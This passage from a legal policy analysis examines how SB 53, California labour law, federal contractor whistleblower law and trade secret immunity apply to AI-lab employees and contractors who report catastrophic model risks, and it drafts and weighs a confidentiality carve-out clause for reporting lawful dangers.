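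As with the broken promise, the sentence on unlawful acts would let her tell a journalist about the fraud, but it would not protect her from trade secret liability.

### If the expected harm were 40 deaths

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people in total, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An attack that killed 40 people and badly injured 15 would meet that threshold. The test is the risk of harm on that scale, not the average forecast. If the best estimate is 40 deaths but there is a real chance of 200, the employee could still reasonably believe that the risk is catastrophic.

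If the harm could not plausibly exceed the threshold, she would lose the only clear "yes" in the table. Section 1107.1 would no longer protect a report to the attorney general, so the report would not be "protected by law" under that section. Section 1102.5 would not help without a violation. She would have to ask a court to refuse to enforce the agreement on public policy grounds.

Even if more people could die, she would not always be protected. When SB 53 was still a bill, LawAI gave the example of a model that helps terrorists build and use conventional explosives. The final act would not cover that danger either, even if hundreds of people might die, because its category for help with weapons includes only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

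### If the employee worked outside safety

A billing engineer who came across the test results would probably not be a covered employee under the definition FindLaw publishes. She would have the same contract as the tester, but its exception for disclosures protected by law would not cover her report to the attorney general.

The engineer may have an indirect way to raise the alarm. Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who discloses "information" and does not require that employee to have discovered it. The engineer could take the results to a colleague on the safety team, who could then report them. Many confidentiality agreements allow staff to share information with colleagues who need it for their work, so she might not breach hers. But the colleague would have to accept the risk, and no court has considered such an arrangement.

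If the company had also broken its framework, the engineer could report the violation to the attorney general herself under section 1102.5.

### If the worker were a contractor

SB 53 does not cover independent contractors, although LawAI had praised an earlier version of the bill for including them, along with subcontractors and unpaid advisors. Unless a court treated the contractor who ran the tests as an employee, the carve-out would not cover a report to the attorney general, or one to the testing body, which it might otherwise cover.

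The lawyer's row would not change, because the trade secret immunity treats contractors as employees, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office.

### If the company did the work under a federal contract

Section 4712 of Title 41, the contractor whistleblower law, would protect the employee from reprisals if she told a member of Congress about the danger. The composite would also permit the report, as a disclosure protected by law.

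The state attorney general probably qualifies as well, because the section covers authorized officials of the Justice Department "or other law enforcement agency" and does not limit that phrase to federal agencies (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information*, 2016). The testing body qualifies only if its staff oversee the contract, which they might if it had commissioned the work. The rows for the researcher and the journalist would not change.

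*Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*, a fact sheet from the U.S. House of Representatives' whistleblower office, states broadly that employers may not use internal confidentiality agreements to prohibit whistleblowing. But the Federal Acquisition Regulation's contract clause does not cover reports of danger, so the company might still sue her for breach of contract. She could also still face a trade secret claim, because section 4712 does not mention such claims.

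A federal contract could also reduce her protection under SB 53, which does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the contract's terms. If the agency had required everyone to keep the test results secret, she might lose SB 53's protection for a report to the attorney general but gain section 4712's protection for a report to Congress.

### The words that decide the result

The wording "possible violation" helps an employee who is unsure of the facts or the law, but not one who knows that no law applies. KBR's original wording is narrower because it covers only violations of "federal law or regulation." If an employer copied it, the carve-out does not cover a breach of SB 53, a state law. Section 1107.1 would protect a safety researcher anyway, but the billing engineer would have to rely on section 1102.5, which does not mention contracts.

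"Charged with the enforcement of any law" excludes Congress, which makes laws, and an office that only tests models. The phrase does not require the agency to enforce the particular law at issue. If the testing office belonged to a larger department that enforces other laws, as the Commerce Department enforces export controls, the employee could argue that the department counts as the agency. The company would reply that she wrote to the testing office, and a court could accept either view.

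OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) adds bodies "authorized to receive reports under applicable law," which need not be enforcement agencies. It does not explain what counts as authorization. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to let the public report critical safety incidents, so the law clearly authorizes that office to receive those reports. But a release that has not yet hurt anyone is usually not a critical safety incident, so on a strict reading the office is not authorized to receive warnings about it. A federal testing body might have no statute about receiving reports, even if it accepts them.

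The broader reading, that an agency is authorized if it may lawfully accept the information, fits OpenAI's policy better because under the policy, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority." This wording does not tie the authority to the subject of the report, as the federal contracting clause does with the narrower phrase "authorized to receive such information." No court appears to have considered either reading of OpenAI's policy.

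The phrase "protected by law" has the largest effect in the original case but is the least informative to the employee. It permits her report to the attorney general, but she would realize that only if she knew about section 1107.1. The phrase also protects a safety researcher but not a contractor who sits beside her, even if both signed the same wording. KBR's version covers only disclosures protected by federal whistleblower provisions, so it would not cover a report that only SB 53 protects.

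An employee still has a reason to prefer a contract that permits every disclosure "protected by law." Some statutes protect a worker from dismissal without clearly preventing a suit for breach of contract. A company that includes the phrase has arguably agreed not to sue over any report that such a statute covers, though this reading is also untested.

The sample clause that London recommended is weaker in this respect. It preserves any "protected right" to file a charge or complaint with an enforcement agency, so an employee reporting a lawful danger would first have to find a law that gave her that right. Even then, the clause would not cover reports to Congress or a testing body.

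### A clause for lawful dangers

A company could cover the original case by adding the following text to its standard carve-out. No court or agency has reviewed it.

> You may report information that you reasonably believe shows a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law or company policy. You may report it in confidence to a state attorney general, a member or committee of Congress, or any federal or state body that tests, oversees or regulates the technology, even if that body has no enforcement powers. You may also consult a lawyer in confidence. You may include documents that you are allowed to see and that the recipient needs in order to understand the danger, even if they contain the company's trade secrets. You may not include model weights, or instructions that would help someone cause the harm, unless the official recipient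 asks for them and provides a secure way to send them. You do not need the company's permission and do not have to notify it. The company consents to these disclosures and will not sue, dismiss or otherwise penalize you for them. This clause covers employees and contractors, continues after you leave, and overrides any conflicting term in your agreements with the company. It does not limit your other rights.

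The company's consent matters most, because trade secret law punishes disclosure without the owner's permission. A company can therefore protect by contract disclosures about lawful conduct, which the federal immunity does not cover. It can consent only for its own secrets, so the clause could not authorize an employee to disclose a customer's confidential data or classified information, or to ignore secrecy duties she owes directly to a federal agency.

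The clause would permit disclosure to the attorney general, the member of Congress, the testing body and the lawyer. It would apply even if the expected harm were 40 deaths, or if the worker were a contractor or had a job outside safety. The danger would still have to be substantial and specific.

The clause's last sentence makes clear that the confidentiality condition does not apply to someone who reports securities fraud to the SEC. Without that sentence, an employee might think the condition applied to every report, and the clause could itself violate Rule 21F-17.

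The clause still does not cover disclosures to the researcher or the journalist. A company that wanted to go further could name an independent research group that had already agreed to keep its secrets. It could also let staff say publicly that they consider a release dangerous, as long as they do not reveal unpublished details.

### What the clause would cost the employer

The company would give up the right to sue or punish people who had reasonable grounds for a warning that turned out to be wrong. Experts often disagree about the risk from a new model, so some reports would be mistaken, and managers would spend time answering officials' questions about releases that were safe. After an accident, victims' lawyers might use an earlier report to show that the company had known about the danger.

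More people would also see the company's secrets. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, but that exemption does not clearly extend to reports from the billing engineer or the contractor. Other exemptions might apply, but the company could not be sure of them in advance. The company could reduce the risk by allowing only a summary to go to Congress and reserving technical documents for the attorney general and the testing body, but a congressional office would then find it harder to judge whether the warning was sound.

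The clause would add less burden for the company where employees are covered by SB 53, which already prevents it from using a contract to stop them from reporting catastrophic danger to the attorney general. Most of the new burden would come from protecting reports of smaller dangers, reports to other recipients, and reports by people SB 53 does not cover. The clause would not weaken the company's claims against someone who took designs to a competitor or leaked them to the press.

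If only one developer adopted the clause, it might face more questions from officials than a rival that had an equally dangerous model but required its staff to stay silent. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer a legal requirement that applies to all of them.

The clause would also have to go into every relevant document. London recounted that the SEC fined GQG Partners, an investment adviser in Florida, $500,000 even though the firm had adopted policies to comply with Rule 21F-17. The faulty terms were in a nondisclosure agreement for job candidates, a settlement with a former employee, and a confidentiality agreement for staff.
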